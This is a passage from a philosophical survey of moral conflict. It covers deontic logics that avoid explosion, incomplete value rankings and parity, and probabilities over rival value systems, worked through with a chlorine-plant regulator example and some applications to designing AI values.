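Nair proves that no deontic logic can have everything we wanted from it, so more ingenuity would not remove these difficulties. Suppose a logic allows Smith's inference and also the inference from OA to O(A or B), which is a case of inheritance. Given OA and O(not-A), we can derive O(A or B) from OA, and then OB, for any B, by the same steps as Smith. The proof's only assumptions about logical consequence are that adding premises never destroys a conclusion (monotonicity) and that a conclusion can be used as a premise in further reasoning (cut).

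Nair thinks both assumptions are beyond dispute for logical consequence, where true premises guarantee a true conclusion. But he denies that good reasoning has to satisfy both. We often draw a conclusion and take it back when we learn more, and reasoning about obligations may work the same way.

Adaptive logics make this precise. Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte's *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation* starts from the logic without aggregation and uses two operators, one for what is obligatory by some standard and one for what is obligatory by every standard. A reasoner treats each obligation of the weaker kind as one of the stronger kind, which she can aggregate freely, unless the premises show that it is involved in a conflict. The premises show no conflict involving Smith's two obligations, so they can be aggregated and he ought to serve. The regulator can't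 aggregate hers because they conflict, so she never reaches line 3. If a reasoner discovers a conflict later in a proof, she withdraws whatever depended on assuming there was none. When the premises contain no conflict, the results are exactly those of standard deontic logic.

The method also covers conflicts that do not consist of a statement and its negation. Bob has promised to invite John to his birthday party and has promised to invite Peter, but he has promised his girlfriend not to invite both of them. He can keep any two of these promises but not all three. Meheus and colleagues derive no direct conflict from this, because no single promise requires what another forbids.

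The conclusions still depend heavily on how one writes down the obligations. Horty imagines someone who ought to visit her parents and notify them, and ought to do the same for her spouse's parents, but cannot visit both. The adaptive logic implies that she ought to notify both couples, which is silly if she will visit only one. Meheus and colleagues reply with a case of the same form. A parent ought to attend a daughter's wedding and buy her a gift, and ought to do the same for a son who is marrying elsewhere on the same day. Here the logic correctly implies that the parent ought to buy both gifts. They conclude that Horty's formula was wrong because it omits the condition that one should notify people only if one is going to visit them. This defence is reasonable, but it means that somebody has to understand the case quite well before the logic can give the right answer.

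Strasser and colleagues apply the adaptive method to restricted inheritance. Obligations then count as free of conflict wherever possible, and the user no longer has to supply the permissions.

### Obeying as many commands as possible

In 1973, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen instead defined obligations in terms of the commands behind them. His simplest account makes A obligatory if some command cannot be fulfilled without A. This amounts to the logic without aggregation, so it cannot establish that Smith ought to serve. His second account compares possible outcomes by the commands they fulfil. OA is true if some outcome with A fulfils a set of commands that no outcome without A fulfils in full. Smith can fulfil both of his commands by serving and not fighting, but he cannot fulfil both without serving, so he ought to serve.

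Horty later reconstructed this account in default logic, a formalism that artificial intelligence researchers had developed for rules of thumb such as "birds fly". Each command becomes a default, a rule to accept its content unless that would be inconsistent with what one has already accepted. Applying as many defaults as possible gives a set of statements called an extension. Smith's commands have one extension, which contains "Smith serves". The regulator's commands have two, one in which the plant runs and one in which it does not. Horty showed that van Fraassen's obligations are the statements that belong to at least one extension. The regulator therefore has both OA and O(not-A), but no extension contains "A and not-A" or "the regulator floods the village", so she is not obliged to bring about either.

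This violates cut, so Nair's proof does not apply to it. "The plant runs or the village floods" follows from the command to run the plant, but it is not itself a command. If it were, the regulator could combine it with the command not to run the plant, and one extension would include the flood.

One can also count as obligatory only what belongs to every extension. The difference matters for a rescuer who can save either of two drowning twins but not both. If belonging to one extension is enough, she ought to save the first twin and ought to save the second. Since saving the second means not saving the first, it also follows that she ought not to save the first, which is hard to accept. If belonging to every extension is required, she ought to save one or the other but has no obligation to save either twin in particular. The choice between the two readings depends on whether we think a rescuer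 who saves one twin has still failed to do something she ought to have done.

Both readings depend on how one divides the commands. Goble describes Thomas, who ought to pay taxes and either fight or serve, but also ought to not pay taxes and not fight. Most people would say he ought to serve. If each "ought" is a single command, neither of the two extensions contains "Thomas serves". If we split each command at the "and", both do. A legislator who joins two duties in one sentence probably does not expect this to change which duties follow.

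Default logic also suits obligations that have exceptions. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) applies a proof system with defaults to rules such as "you ought not kill Fido", which gives way if Fido is attacking a child. The more specific rule settles this conflict, unlike the case of the twins, in which neither has a better claim than the other.

### Whether the code itself is inconsistent

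Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that it can be reasonable to accept a moral code that produces conflicts, which none of the above shows. In her view, a set of rules is consistent if people could obey all of them in at least one possible world. She compared moral rules to a simple card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules clash when a red ace meets a black two, but under some shuffles no such pair comes up. The regulator's principles are consistent by this test, because she could satisfy everybody in a world where the plant was safe or the neighbours had agreed to the danger. Marcus concluded that we should try to arrange our lives and institutions so that such conflicts arise less often, which for the regulator might mean finding the waterworks another supplier.

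The test distinguishes between two results about populations from the previous section. The four conditions on a ranking contradict one another in every possible world, because they compare possible populations regardless of which one exists. Arrhenius's version about right and wrong choices causes a conflict only for someone who can choose among all the populations, so everyone can obey the rules in a world where nobody ever has that choice. But the test is a low standard, since a code could pass it even if its rules clashed every day in the actual world.

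Legal systems function with such codes. In another chapter of the handbook, Hansson imagines a country whose law lets employers hire and fire as they please. Parliament then adds a right not to suffer discrimination, without repealing the old rule. A legal system keeps both rules and settles each clash as it comes up, sometimes in favour of one and sometimes the other. By contrast, someone who thought La Paz was the capital of Bolivia and learns that it is Sucre normally gives up the old belief at once.

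Many philosophers accept all this for prima facie obligations, which count in favour of an act but can be outweighed by others. They deny that obligations can still conflict once everything is taken into account. On their view, Ada has two prima facie obligations. If her son is a little afraid of the circus and her career depends on the meeting, her only obligation all things considered is to attend the meeting. If neither obligation outweighs the other, she ought to do one or the other, as with the twins.

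This view keeps axiom D and the rest of standard deontic logic for obligations all things considered, but Goble shows that it needs careful formulation. One definition says that an act is obligatory all things considered if the prima facie obligation to do it outweighs every competing one. In a tie, no obligation outweighs all its competitors, so this definition fails to produce even an obligation to do one act or the other. Accounts that start from ranked basic commands can handle ties correctly while respecting standard deontic logic, so logic alone does not refute the view. Logic alone does not establish the view either, because the logics that permit conflicts are also consistent.

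### Choosing when no plan satisfies every value

Programmers who build values into a machine need it to choose even when the values conflict. One method is value-based argumentation, in which arguments for and against an option appeal to values, and the ranking of those values helps decide which arguments survive attack. In *CAVA*, McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues describe a garden sprinkler that should keep the plants watered but also save water. Normally watering has priority, so the only surviving argument is for turning the sprinkler on. When it rains, the garden gets wet anyway, and the designers remove the priority. An argument for turning the sprinkler on is still acceptable, since the garden will be watered, but leaving it off is better because it serves both values.

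*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) defines a moral conflict as a situation in which no plan, however long, satisfies all of an agent's values. It sorts the values into levels, because only minimizing the number of violated values would treat "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open" as equally important. To compare two plans, the agent looks at the top level first and moves down only if both plans satisfy the same values there.

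Their example is a hospital robot that delivers blood and finds someone blocking its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying and, near an operating theatre, dangerous. Its top value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. If arriving on time ranks below both, the robot asks. For an urgent delivery, the designers can rank arriving on time above not annoying people, so the robot uses the horn. Near the operating theatre, it asks under either ranking.

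Comparing two given plans in this way is fast, and one can always explain the result by pointing to the level at which the plans differ. Finding out whether a conflict exists is much harder. Grandi and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. Their framework also treats values only as satisfied or violated, so it is less suited to a value that comes in degrees, such as safety at the plant.

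The designers have to supply the levels, and sometimes they will have no reason to put one value above another. If saving each twin is a separate value on the same level, a plan that saves the first and a plan that saves the second satisfy different values, and neither set contains the other, so the comparison leaves the two plans unranked. Grandi and colleagues also offer a version that counts how many values a plan satisfies on each level, under which the two plans are equally good.

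## Can a ranking leave some comparisons open?

A ranking can leave some comparisons open without being contradictory. For example, a rescuer who can save only one of two twins may neither rank saving one above saving the other nor judge the two options equally good. Her ranking is then incomplete, which means that for at least one pair of options, it places neither at least as high as the other.

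The founders of expected utility theory doubted that a ranking has to be complete. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who found it "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate idealization. Robert Aumann published the first systematic version of the theory without completeness in 1962. He thought that none of the standard axioms described real people well, but completeness was the only one he found "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

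### Several utility functions instead of one

A single utility function always gives a complete ranking, so it cannot represent a gap. A set of utility functions can. The rule is unanimity:

A is at least as good as B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every function u in the set

A is better than B if every function scores A at least as high as B and at least one scores A higher. The two are equal if every function gives them the same score. If one function scores A higher and another scores B higher, they are uncompared. This ranking is always transitive because each function's ordering is transitive.

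We can treat the two columns of the plant example as two such functions. Run scores 100 on Welfare and 0 on Rights, Retrofit scores 80 and 60, and Close scores 0 and 100. The two columns order every pair differently, so all three options are uncompared. Now suppose an engineer suggests Patch, a few cheap repairs with the plant running at reduced output, which scores 40 on both. Retrofit scores higher than Patch on both, so it is better, and the regulator can conclude this without deciding how much the neighbours' claim counts.

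She can also add functions between the two extremes. If the scores share a common scale, as the example stipulates, she can give Welfare a weight w and Rights the rest:

w × Welfare + (1 − w) × Rights

Suppose she is sure only that w lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Retrofit then scores between 68 and 72, while Run and Close never score above 60. Retrofit is therefore better than both, but the ranking still leaves open how Run and Close compare.

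Many incomplete rankings can be represented by a set of utility functions, with A at least as good as B when its expected utility is at least as high on every function. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok prove this for preferences between lotteries that satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness. Their proof needs a technical condition on the prizes, which any finite list of prizes meets. The main axiom is independence, which requires that if A is at least as good as B, then a 30 per cent chance of A is at least as good as a 30 per cent chance of B, provided the other 70 per cent is the same in both. McCarthy and colleagues prove that independence and a common continuity axiom are not always enough for such a representation when the space of options has uncountably many dimensions.

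A simpler representation gives each option an interval. Faroldi (2021), in *Towards a Logic of Value and Disagreement via Imprecise Measures*, imagines a traveller who is insuring her luggage and does not know what value to put down for a sweater her grandmother made just before dying. It is worth little as a sweater but is priceless to her. Faroldi gives each person a set of value measures and takes the interval from the lowest value to the highest. But intervals alone discard information. With w between 0.4 and 0.6, Run scores from 40 to 60. Suppose the owner also opens a free clinic for the neighbours, which adds one point on both systems. The interval is then 41 to 61, which overlaps almost completely with the first, yet the version with the clinic scores higher on every function.

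### Uncompared is not the same as equal

The small-improvement argument is the usual argument that a gap in a ranking is not just a tie. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, sets it out with two careers, one as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, described so that neither seems better than the other. If the lawyer's salary is raised by $1,000, the legal career is better than it was, but it still does not seem better than the philosophical one. If the two original careers had been equal, the improved legal career would have to be better than the philosophical one, since anything better than one of two equals is better than the other.

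The plant example works the same way. Run with the clinic added (Run+) scores 101 and 1. It is better than Run, but Close still scores 99 points higher on Rights, so the ranking leaves Run+ and Close uncompared.

The difference between a gap and a tie can also show up in behaviour. In *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, Cailloux and Destercke (2017) mention a proposal by Danan and Ziegelmeyer to infer a gap when somebody will pay a small price to postpone a decision. A person who thought the options equal would have no reason to pay. Asking people to pick one of two options hides this difference, which is one reason Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, want artificial assistants to allow for gaps.

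### What a gap might be

A set of utility functions can leave two options unranked, but it doesn't show why. On one interpretation, one option is better or the two are equal, and nobody has found out which. This is plainly right for some pairs. Cailloux and Destercke describe decision aids that start from a few statements by a client and keep every model of her preferences that fits them. The aid recommends A over B only if A ranks above B in all the remaining models, and further questions would settle many of the unranked pairs. Other decision aids leave pairs unranked deliberately. In one example, an option wins on two of three criteria but scores so badly on the third that a veto applies, and the pair stays unranked even though the client's preferences are completely specified.

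Chang denies that all gaps in a ranking come from ignorance. Someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea may judge that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. She doesn't seem to be ignorant of anything relevant, since she is the authority on what tastes better to her. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that her memory of the coffee is fading by the time she tastes the tea. Chang replied with the example of two dresses hanging side by side.

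This still leaves the cases that matter most, because nobody has the same authority over which career is better or which policy is more just. Chang gives an abstract argument for these cases. Take two very different careers, X and Y, and suppose that X would be better than Y with enough extra salary and worse with enough taken away. Suppose also that a one-dollar change can never turn X from worse than Y into better than Y. Then at some salary X is neither better nor worse than Y. If X were exactly equal to Y at that salary, fifty cents more would make it better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a one-dollar change would turn it from worse into better, which the second assumption rules out. So at that salary X is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to Y.

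Someone who attributes the gap to ignorance can deny the premise about the dollar and hold that there is a sharp boundary we cannot find. The premise also resembles the claim that one hair never makes the difference between being bald and not bald, which suggests that the gap might be vagueness. John Broome defends this reading, holding that it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. A set of utility functions suits this reading well, because each function can stand for one way of making "better" precise. Espinoza, in *The small improvement argument* (2008), claims that we cannot use the argument to distinguish vagueness from a real failure of comparison.

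Broome went further and argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. His proof depends on a principle about comparatives, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports that philosophers have found many counterexamples to it. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, Wlodek Rabinowicz also doubts the proof and offers a model that allows both vagueness and incomparability. Chang objects that we can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation and lose nothing, but if we stipulated that the legal career was better, the question of how the careers really compare would still seem open. That is a fair description of how hard choices feel, but someone who thinks "better" is vague could reply that the two cases feel different because we care more about careers than about baldness.

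If the gap is neither ignorance nor vagueness, most philosophers have called it incomparability, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between the options. Chang thinks there is a fourth relation, parity, besides better, worse and equal. She supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one she names Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly better than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect cannot make two such different artists incomparable if they were comparable before. Mozart must therefore be comparable with each sculptor back up the series, including Michelangelo.

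Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable", much as one could "prove" that a bald man has a full head of hair by adding one hair at a time. Chang had anticipated this objection and replied that comparability does not come in degrees, but she admitted that this reply might not be decisive. She also restricts the argument to cases where one can balance the relevant respects against each other. If one ranks by unanimity because no balancing is possible, a small change can make two incomparable options comparable, or the reverse. For example, if two people's welfare is 10 and 9 in one situation and 9 and 10 in another, neither situation is better by unanimity, but raising the first person's welfare in the second situation to 10 makes that situation better.

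Rabinowicz defines parity in a way that fits sets of functions. One option is better than another if rationality requires us to prefer it, and two options are on a par if we may prefer either. Each function in the set then represents one permissible way of preferring. The same mathematics therefore fits all four readings, but they have different implications for what the regulator should do next. She might discover which option is better by thinking more if she is ignorant, but not if the options are on a par.

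### How many gaps it takes to escape a cycle

Eckersley uses incomplete rankings to escape cyclic impossibility theorems, such as Arrhenius's about populations. If a condition requires A to be at least as good as B, leaving the two unranked does not fully satisfy it, but does not put B above A either. Eckersley calls this uncertain satisfaction. His first theorem shows that this method escapes a cycle only if at least two of the cycle's conditions are undecided.

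To prove it, let the conditions require

x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ ≥ x₁

where ≥ means "at least as good as" and at least one link is strict. (If no link were strict, one could satisfy them all by ranking everything as equal.) Suppose that only the last condition is undecided, so that xₙ and x₁ are uncompared. All the other conditions hold, so by transitivity x₁ ≥ xₙ. But then xₙ and x₁ are compared after all, which contradicts the supposition. The same argument works for any other single link, because one can start numbering the cycle anywhere.

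In the population example, the cycle was Few ≥ Crowd > Level ≥ Mixed ≥ Few, where Few is the small population of excellent lives and Crowd is the large one of lives barely worth living. If only the first link is undecided, the other three make Crowd better than Few, which violates Quality. If the link between Mixed and Few is also undecided, the contradiction disappears, but Few and Level must then be uncompared too. If Few were at least as good as Level, it would be at least as good as Mixed, and if Level were at least as good as Few, Crowd would be better than Few. Either result would settle a pair that was left undecided. Leaving these two adjacent links undecided therefore leaves three pairs uncompared, while leaving two opposite links undecided leaves four.

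Eckersley suggests that a theory of Broome's meets his minimum. On this theory, it is vague how good a life must be before adding it makes the world better. We can represent the vagueness by a set of functions, each of which subtracts a threshold c from every person's welfare and adds up the results. Let c range from 0 to 10:

| Population | Score if c = 0 (millions) | Score if c = 10 (millions) |
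|---|---|---|
| Few | 100 | 90 |
| Crowd | 603 | −1,407 |
| Level | 402 | −1,608 |
| Mixed | 301 | −1,709 |

Crowd is better than Level, and Level is better than Mixed, on every function. The ranking leaves Few uncompared with all three, because Few scores lowest when c is 0 and highest when c is 10. Eckersley reads Dominance Addition as requiring Mixed to be at least as good as Few, so he counts two conditions as undecided. Arrhenius's wording requires only that Mixed be "not worse" than Few, which is true if the two are uncompared. Someone who accepts Arrhenius's wording therefore weakens only Quality, from the claim that Few is at least as good as every crowd to the claim that no crowd is better than Few.

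This escape gives up fairly little, but it requires an unusual kind of gap, because Crowd must never become better than Few, however many people we add to it. Chang, who favours a similar response to the Repugnant Conclusion, admits that most gaps are not so persistent. If two careers are on a par, a large enough raise in one makes it better. Another drawback is that, under the thresholds above, adding people whose welfare is 5 is never an improvement, even though their lives are worth living. Eckersley's theorem gives the minimum number of undecided conditions but does not determine which ones to leave undecided.

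### Choosing from an incomplete ranking

The usual rule of choosing an option at least as good as every other fails when no such option exists. Decision theorists have developed several replacements, mostly for people who cannot settle on one set of probabilities. These rules also apply directly to sets of utility functions. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare three of them in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. All three reduce to maximising expected utility when the set has only one member.

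An option is maximal if no other option scores higher on every function. It is E-admissible, a term from the philosopher Isaac Levi, if at least one function gives it the highest score, ties included. Every E-admissible option is maximal, as *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) points out, because no other option scores higher on the function that ranks it first. But a maximal option is not always E-admissible.

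Suppose the regulator leaves w completely open, from 0 to 1. Run scores 100w, Retrofit 60 + 20w, and Close 100 − 100w. Retrofit overtakes Close at w = 1/3, and Run overtakes Retrofit at w = 3/4. Close is therefore best below 1/3, Retrofit between 1/3 and 3/4, and Run above 3/4, so all three are E-admissible. Patch, at 40 on both systems, is not even maximal, because Retrofit always beats it. Now let the engineer improve Patch by keeping less chlorine on the site, so that both systems score it 65:

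| Weight of Welfare | Run | Retrofit | Close | Patch | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 64 | 80 | 65 | Close |
| 1/3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 65 | Retrofit and Close |
| 0.5 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 65 | Retrofit |
| 0.8 | 80 | 76 | 20 | 65 | Run |

Retrofit beats the new Patch only when w is above 0.25, Close beats it only when w is below 0.35, and Run beats it only when w is above 0.65. Patch is maximal because no single option beats it at every weight. But at every weight at least one option beats it, so it is never best and is not E-admissible.

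Levi's rule seems right to forbid Patch here, since the regulator knows that she could do better whatever the correct weight is. The rule still allows some compromises, such as Retrofit. But if asked why she rejected Patch, she could not name a better option, only say that either Retrofit or Close would have been better.

A lottery weakens this defence of Patch. If she orders Retrofit with probability 0.85 and Close with probability 0.15, the expected scores are 68 on Welfare and 66 on Rights. Both beat Patch's scores, so Patch is no longer maximal. A regulator might have good reasons not to decide a plant's future by lottery, and a lottery might be wrong according to Rights. Schervish and colleagues also show that comparing options in pairs has limits even when all such mixtures are available.

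Levi's rule, awkwardly, depends on whether the set contains the intermediate weightings. If the regulator's set contains only pure Welfare and pure Rights, Retrofit is best on neither, and the rule leaves her with Run and Close. Maximality gives the same answer either way because it requires only pairwise comparisons, as *Finite approximations to coherent choice* (2012) notes, and an option that beats another on both extremes also beats it on every weighting between them. The third rule that Schervish and colleagues discuss chooses the option with the highest minimum score. It selects Patch, whose minimum is 65 against Retrofit's 60, so it can require an option that Levi's rule forbids.

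### Whether this gives enough guidance

With w completely open, the first two rules both allow Run, Retrofit and Close, all the options the regulator started with. Critics can fairly complain that she has learned nothing. One reply is that she did not have to say anything about the relative importance of the two systems. She did not even need a common scale, since multiplying every Rights score by ten would leave the same options maximal and E-admissible. If she can narrow w to between 0.4 and 0.6, only Retrofit is left, but then the scale matters, because rescaling the scores changes what a weight of 0.4 means.

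Sometimes she cannot narrow it. Eckersley lists what an artificial agent could do at that point: nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look for a clearly better action, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. He thinks none of these is ideal. If the regulator does nothing, the plant keeps running, which is one of the options she could not rank. Treating Run and Close as equal would commit her to preferring Run+ to Close, which the small-improvement argument was meant to avoid.

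Philosophers also disagree about whether a choice between two options can be justified when the ranking leaves their comparison open. The economist Amartya Sen holds that a choice is justified if no alternative is better. Chang requires a positive relation between the options, so on her view a choice can be justified between options that are on a par but not between incomparable ones.

A ranking with gaps can still guide a choice when the facts are uncertain. In a version of Caspar Hare's puzzle about risk applied to the plant, the regulator can sign one of two orders before a coin lands. The first leads to Run+ on heads and Close+ on tails, where Close+ is Close with one point added on each system. The second leads to Close on heads and Run on tails. However the coin lands, the two orders' results are uncompared. But the first order has an expected score of 51 on both systems and the second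 has 50, so every function ranks the first higher. Hare agrees that we should choose it, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus. Those who disagree can point out that the regulator knows in advance that the first order's result will not be better than the second's.

### Trading down by permissible steps

A more serious objection is that a series of permissible choices can leave someone worse off. The regulator starts with Run+. She may switch to Close, because the two are uncompared, and later from Close to Run for the same reason. She has now given up the clinic and gained nothing in return, and both value systems rank Run below Run+. If someone then offers to restore the clinic for a small fee, she could pay it and repeat the same switches.

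The regulator's case differs from that of the academic whose cyclic preferences made her a money pump. The academic preferred to make each swap, so refusing one would have gone against her preferences. The regulator can refuse any swap without going against her preferences, and she can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up. But this rule requires her to treat Run differently depending on whether she once had Run+, even though the plant, the neighbours and the remaining options are the same. Anyone who thinks rational choice depends only on what one can still get will reject this.

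Nien-hê Hsieh replies that constant switching defeats the point of choosing. A career needs commitment to succeed, and taking one up can change how much the alternatives appeal. Broome thinks this is only sometimes true. In his view, someone who chose law over music has also decided against any worse career in music. Ending up worse off is irrational only if she endorses both decisions at once, not if she has changed her mind and repudiated the earlier one.

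Chang argues that when options are on a par, a person can create a reason for one of them by committing herself to it, and that this reason still counts when she faces the choice again. This is plausible for someone choosing her own career, but a regulator who commits herself to closing the plant also commits the waterworks and the neighbours, who may have wanted to commit to something else. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz apply Chang's idea to the design of AI systems in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They want the people affected to have ways to dissent before and after developers make such a choice, because it commits those people too.

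## Can a conflict be represented as probabilities over consistent value systems?

The regulator can also describe her conflict without leaving any comparison open, by saying how likely each ranking is to be correct. No consistent ranking puts Run above Close and also Close above Run. But she can consistently have a credence of 0.6 that Run is better and 0.4 that Close is better, just as she can expect a 60 per cent chance of rain and a 40 per cent chance of a dry day. The two value systems contradict each other, but each is consistent, and dividing her credence between them does not commit her to accepting both.

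Eckersley proposes this as a second way around the impossibility theorems, alongside incomplete rankings. He imagines a system that is 70 per cent sure A is better and 30 per cent sure B is. To see where such numbers could come from, suppose the regulator adds a third value system, Livelihoods, which ranks the options by how secure they make local jobs. Retrofitting brings building work and keeps the plant open, so Livelihoods ranks Retrofit first.

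| Value system | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 0.5 | Run, Retrofit, Close |
| Rights | 0.3 | Close, Retrofit, Run |
| Livelihoods | 0.2 | Retrofit, Run, Close |

The probability that one option is better than another is the total credence of the systems that rank it higher:

P(A > B) = Σ credence(S), over every system S that ranks A above B

Welfare and Livelihoods rank Run above Close, so Run is better than Close with probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Run is better than Retrofit with probability 0.5. Models of people who choose differently on different occasions use the same sum, and *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* applies it to language models. In those models of choice, the weights describe how often a ranking guides a choice, whereas here they describe how likely the ranking is to be correct.

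The calculation uses only the order of the options, so it needs no common scale, but it also means that 0.7 does not measure how much better Run is. Nor do the pairwise numbers determine how likely each option is to be best. If the regulator gives Welfare and Rights 0.5 each, every pairwise number is 0.5. Equal credence in all six possible rankings gives the same numbers. But Retrofit has no chance of being best in the first case and a one-in-three chance in the second.

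### Which probabilities fit together

Suppose she is 0.9 sure that Run is better than Retrofit and 0.9 sure that Retrofit is better than Close. She cannot then be only 0.5 sure that Run is better than Close. Each of her two judgements fails with probability 0.1, so both hold with probability at least 0.8, and Run is above Close in every ranking where both hold. For any three options,

P(A > B) + P(B > C) − P(A > C) ≤ 1

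Her numbers give 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.3, so no distribution over rankings can produce them.

Doignon and Rexhep (2015), in *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes*, report that for up to five options this condition is enough, together with two obvious ones: no probability is negative, and P(A > B) and P(B > A) add up to 1. With six options, a set of numbers can meet all these conditions even though no probabilities over rankings would produce it. Call the options A1, A2, A3, B1, B2 and B3. Suppose the regulator is certain that each B is better than the two As with a different number, and gives 0.5 to every other pair. Every trio of options then meets the condition. But no ranking that fits her certainties can put A1 above B1 and A2 above B2, because that would complete the cycle A1 > B1 > A2 > B2 > A1. The same holds for the other numbers, so at most one A can rank above the B with its own number.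 The probabilities of A1 > B1, A2 > B2 and A3 > B3 therefore cannot add up to more than 1, but hers add up to 1.5.

A complete list of conditions for six options has 910 entries. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) points out that the list for eight options has at least 488,602,996 entries, although eight options can be ranked in only 40,320 ways.

This matters for machines that learn pairwise comparisons directly rather than deriving them from a list of value systems. Eckersley derives bounds from chains of comparisons and warns that a trained model could violate them. Its outputs could then not represent probabilities over rankings, and its preferences would contradict one another. But the six-option example satisfies all of his bounds, so a designer who checked only those could still miss a contradiction.

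### How much doubt a cycle requires

Eckersley's second theorem concerns the same kind of cycle as his first, with n conditions running from x₁ > x₂ round to xₙ > x₁. Violating a condition here means ranking its two options in the opposite order. Suppose the probability of violating each condition is at most v.

1. If all the conditions except the last hold, x₁ is better than xₙ by transitivity.
2. At least one of those n − 1 conditions fails with probability at most (n − 1)v. So x₁ is better than xₙ with probability at least 1 − (n − 1)v.
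3. Whenever x₁ is better than xₙ, the last condition fails, and we supposed that this has probability at most v.
4. Hence v ≥ 1 − (n − 1)v, which simplifies to v ≥ 1/n.

At least one condition must therefore fail with probability 1/n or more. A shorter argument gives the same result. Every ranking breaks at least one link of the cycle, so the n failure probabilities add up to at least 1 and cannot all be below 1/n. Eckersley rules out ties for simplicity, but the shorter argument also works with ties as long as at least one link in the cycle is strict.

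The board of three from the earlier example reaches this minimum. Suppose the regulator gives each member's ranking a credence of 1/3, and the conditions are Run > Retrofit, Retrofit > Close and Close > Run.

| Ranking, best first | Credence | Link that it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Run, Retrofit, Close | 1/3 | Close > Run |
| Retrofit, Close, Run | 1/3 | Run > Retrofit |
| Close, Run, Retrofit | 1/3 | Retrofit > Close |

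She is 2/3 sure of each link and certain that they are not all true. This is consistent, just as someone can be confident that each lottery ticket will lose while knowing that one will win. But the representation avoids the contradiction only as long as she keeps the probabilities. If she instead accepts every comparison that is more likely true than false, the comparisons form a cycle again.

Usiskin (1964), in *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox*, had already found the same limit for elections, using the same three rankings as his example. He also calculated that if each candidate's score varies independently, at least one link must fail with probability above 1/4, however long the cycle is. For ten links, that probability is at least about 0.27, compared with 0.1 when the scores can vary together. So a designer who gives each option an independent uncertain score has to accept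 more doubt about such a cycle than one who spreads credence over whole value systems.

The theorem implies that at least one of the four conditions on populations has a probability of 1/4 or more of failing. The doubt need not be spread evenly. A convinced total utilitarian doubts only Quality, which then fails with probability 1. Someone who finds Egalitarian Dominance undeniable might give Quality a 0.6 probability of failing, Inequality Aversion 0.3 and Dominance Addition 0.1. Anyone who is certain of three of the conditions must be certain that the fourth is false, so uncertainty about which conditions hold requires doubt about at least two, just as an incomplete ranking requires at least two undecided conditions.

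These probabilities measure how strongly somebody believes that a comparison is wrong, not how often any harm occurs, though Eckersley's phrase "constraint violation" makes the two easy to confuse. If 300 identical plants each have an independent one-in-three chance of leaking this year, about 100 will leak. But suppose the regulator has a credence of 1/3 that closing such a plant is worse than running it, and she closes all 300. The same ranking is correct for every plant, so she is either right about all of them or wrong about all of them, rather than wrong about roughly 100.

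### What the credence is about

Moral realists think that a value system is correct or incorrect regardless of anyone's attitudes, so for them a credence of 0.6 in Welfare is an ordinary degree of belief. Eckersley suggests justifying his probabilities by holding that some ultimately correct ordering exists, whether or not we can discover it.

MacAskill and colleagues separate this degree of belief, which they call certitude, from importance and from robustness. The regulator may be nearly certain that lost jobs matter a little, and much less certain that an unaccepted danger matters a great deal. Her credences express certitude and the scores express importance, but neither measures robustness, which is how resistant her opinion is to change when she gets new information. Someone who has hardly thought about whether insects have rights may start with a low credence that they do and have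 the same credence after reading widely, but it will then be much harder to change.

Someone who thinks values depend on attitudes can use the same probabilities, but has to say whose attitudes count, and at what time. If the regulator's present priorities determine what is right, 0.6 is an estimate of her own psychology, and her past orders are good evidence of those priorities. If what is right depends instead on what she would favour after living in the village for a year, those orders are weaker evidence. What she would favour might also depend on which neighbours she met first. In that case, unless one order of meeting them is better than the others, there is no single final ranking that the credence could describe.

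Non-cognitivists have a harder problem, because they think a moral judgement is a desire, or something like one, rather than a belief. The strength of a desire could represent how sure the regulator is that the neighbours' claim matters, or how much she thinks it matters. It cannot represent both, since she can be unsure of something important and sure of something trivial. The philosopher Michael Smith raised this objection in 2002, and MacAskill and colleagues reject the main replies they consider.

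One reply measures importance by the strength of her desire to protect the neighbours, and certitude by the strength of her desire to *have* that desire. But if a demon were going to harm her family unless she wanted to keep all her promises, she would badly want to have that desire without becoming any surer that she ought to keep them. Desires also have no natural maximum to correspond to a credence of 1.

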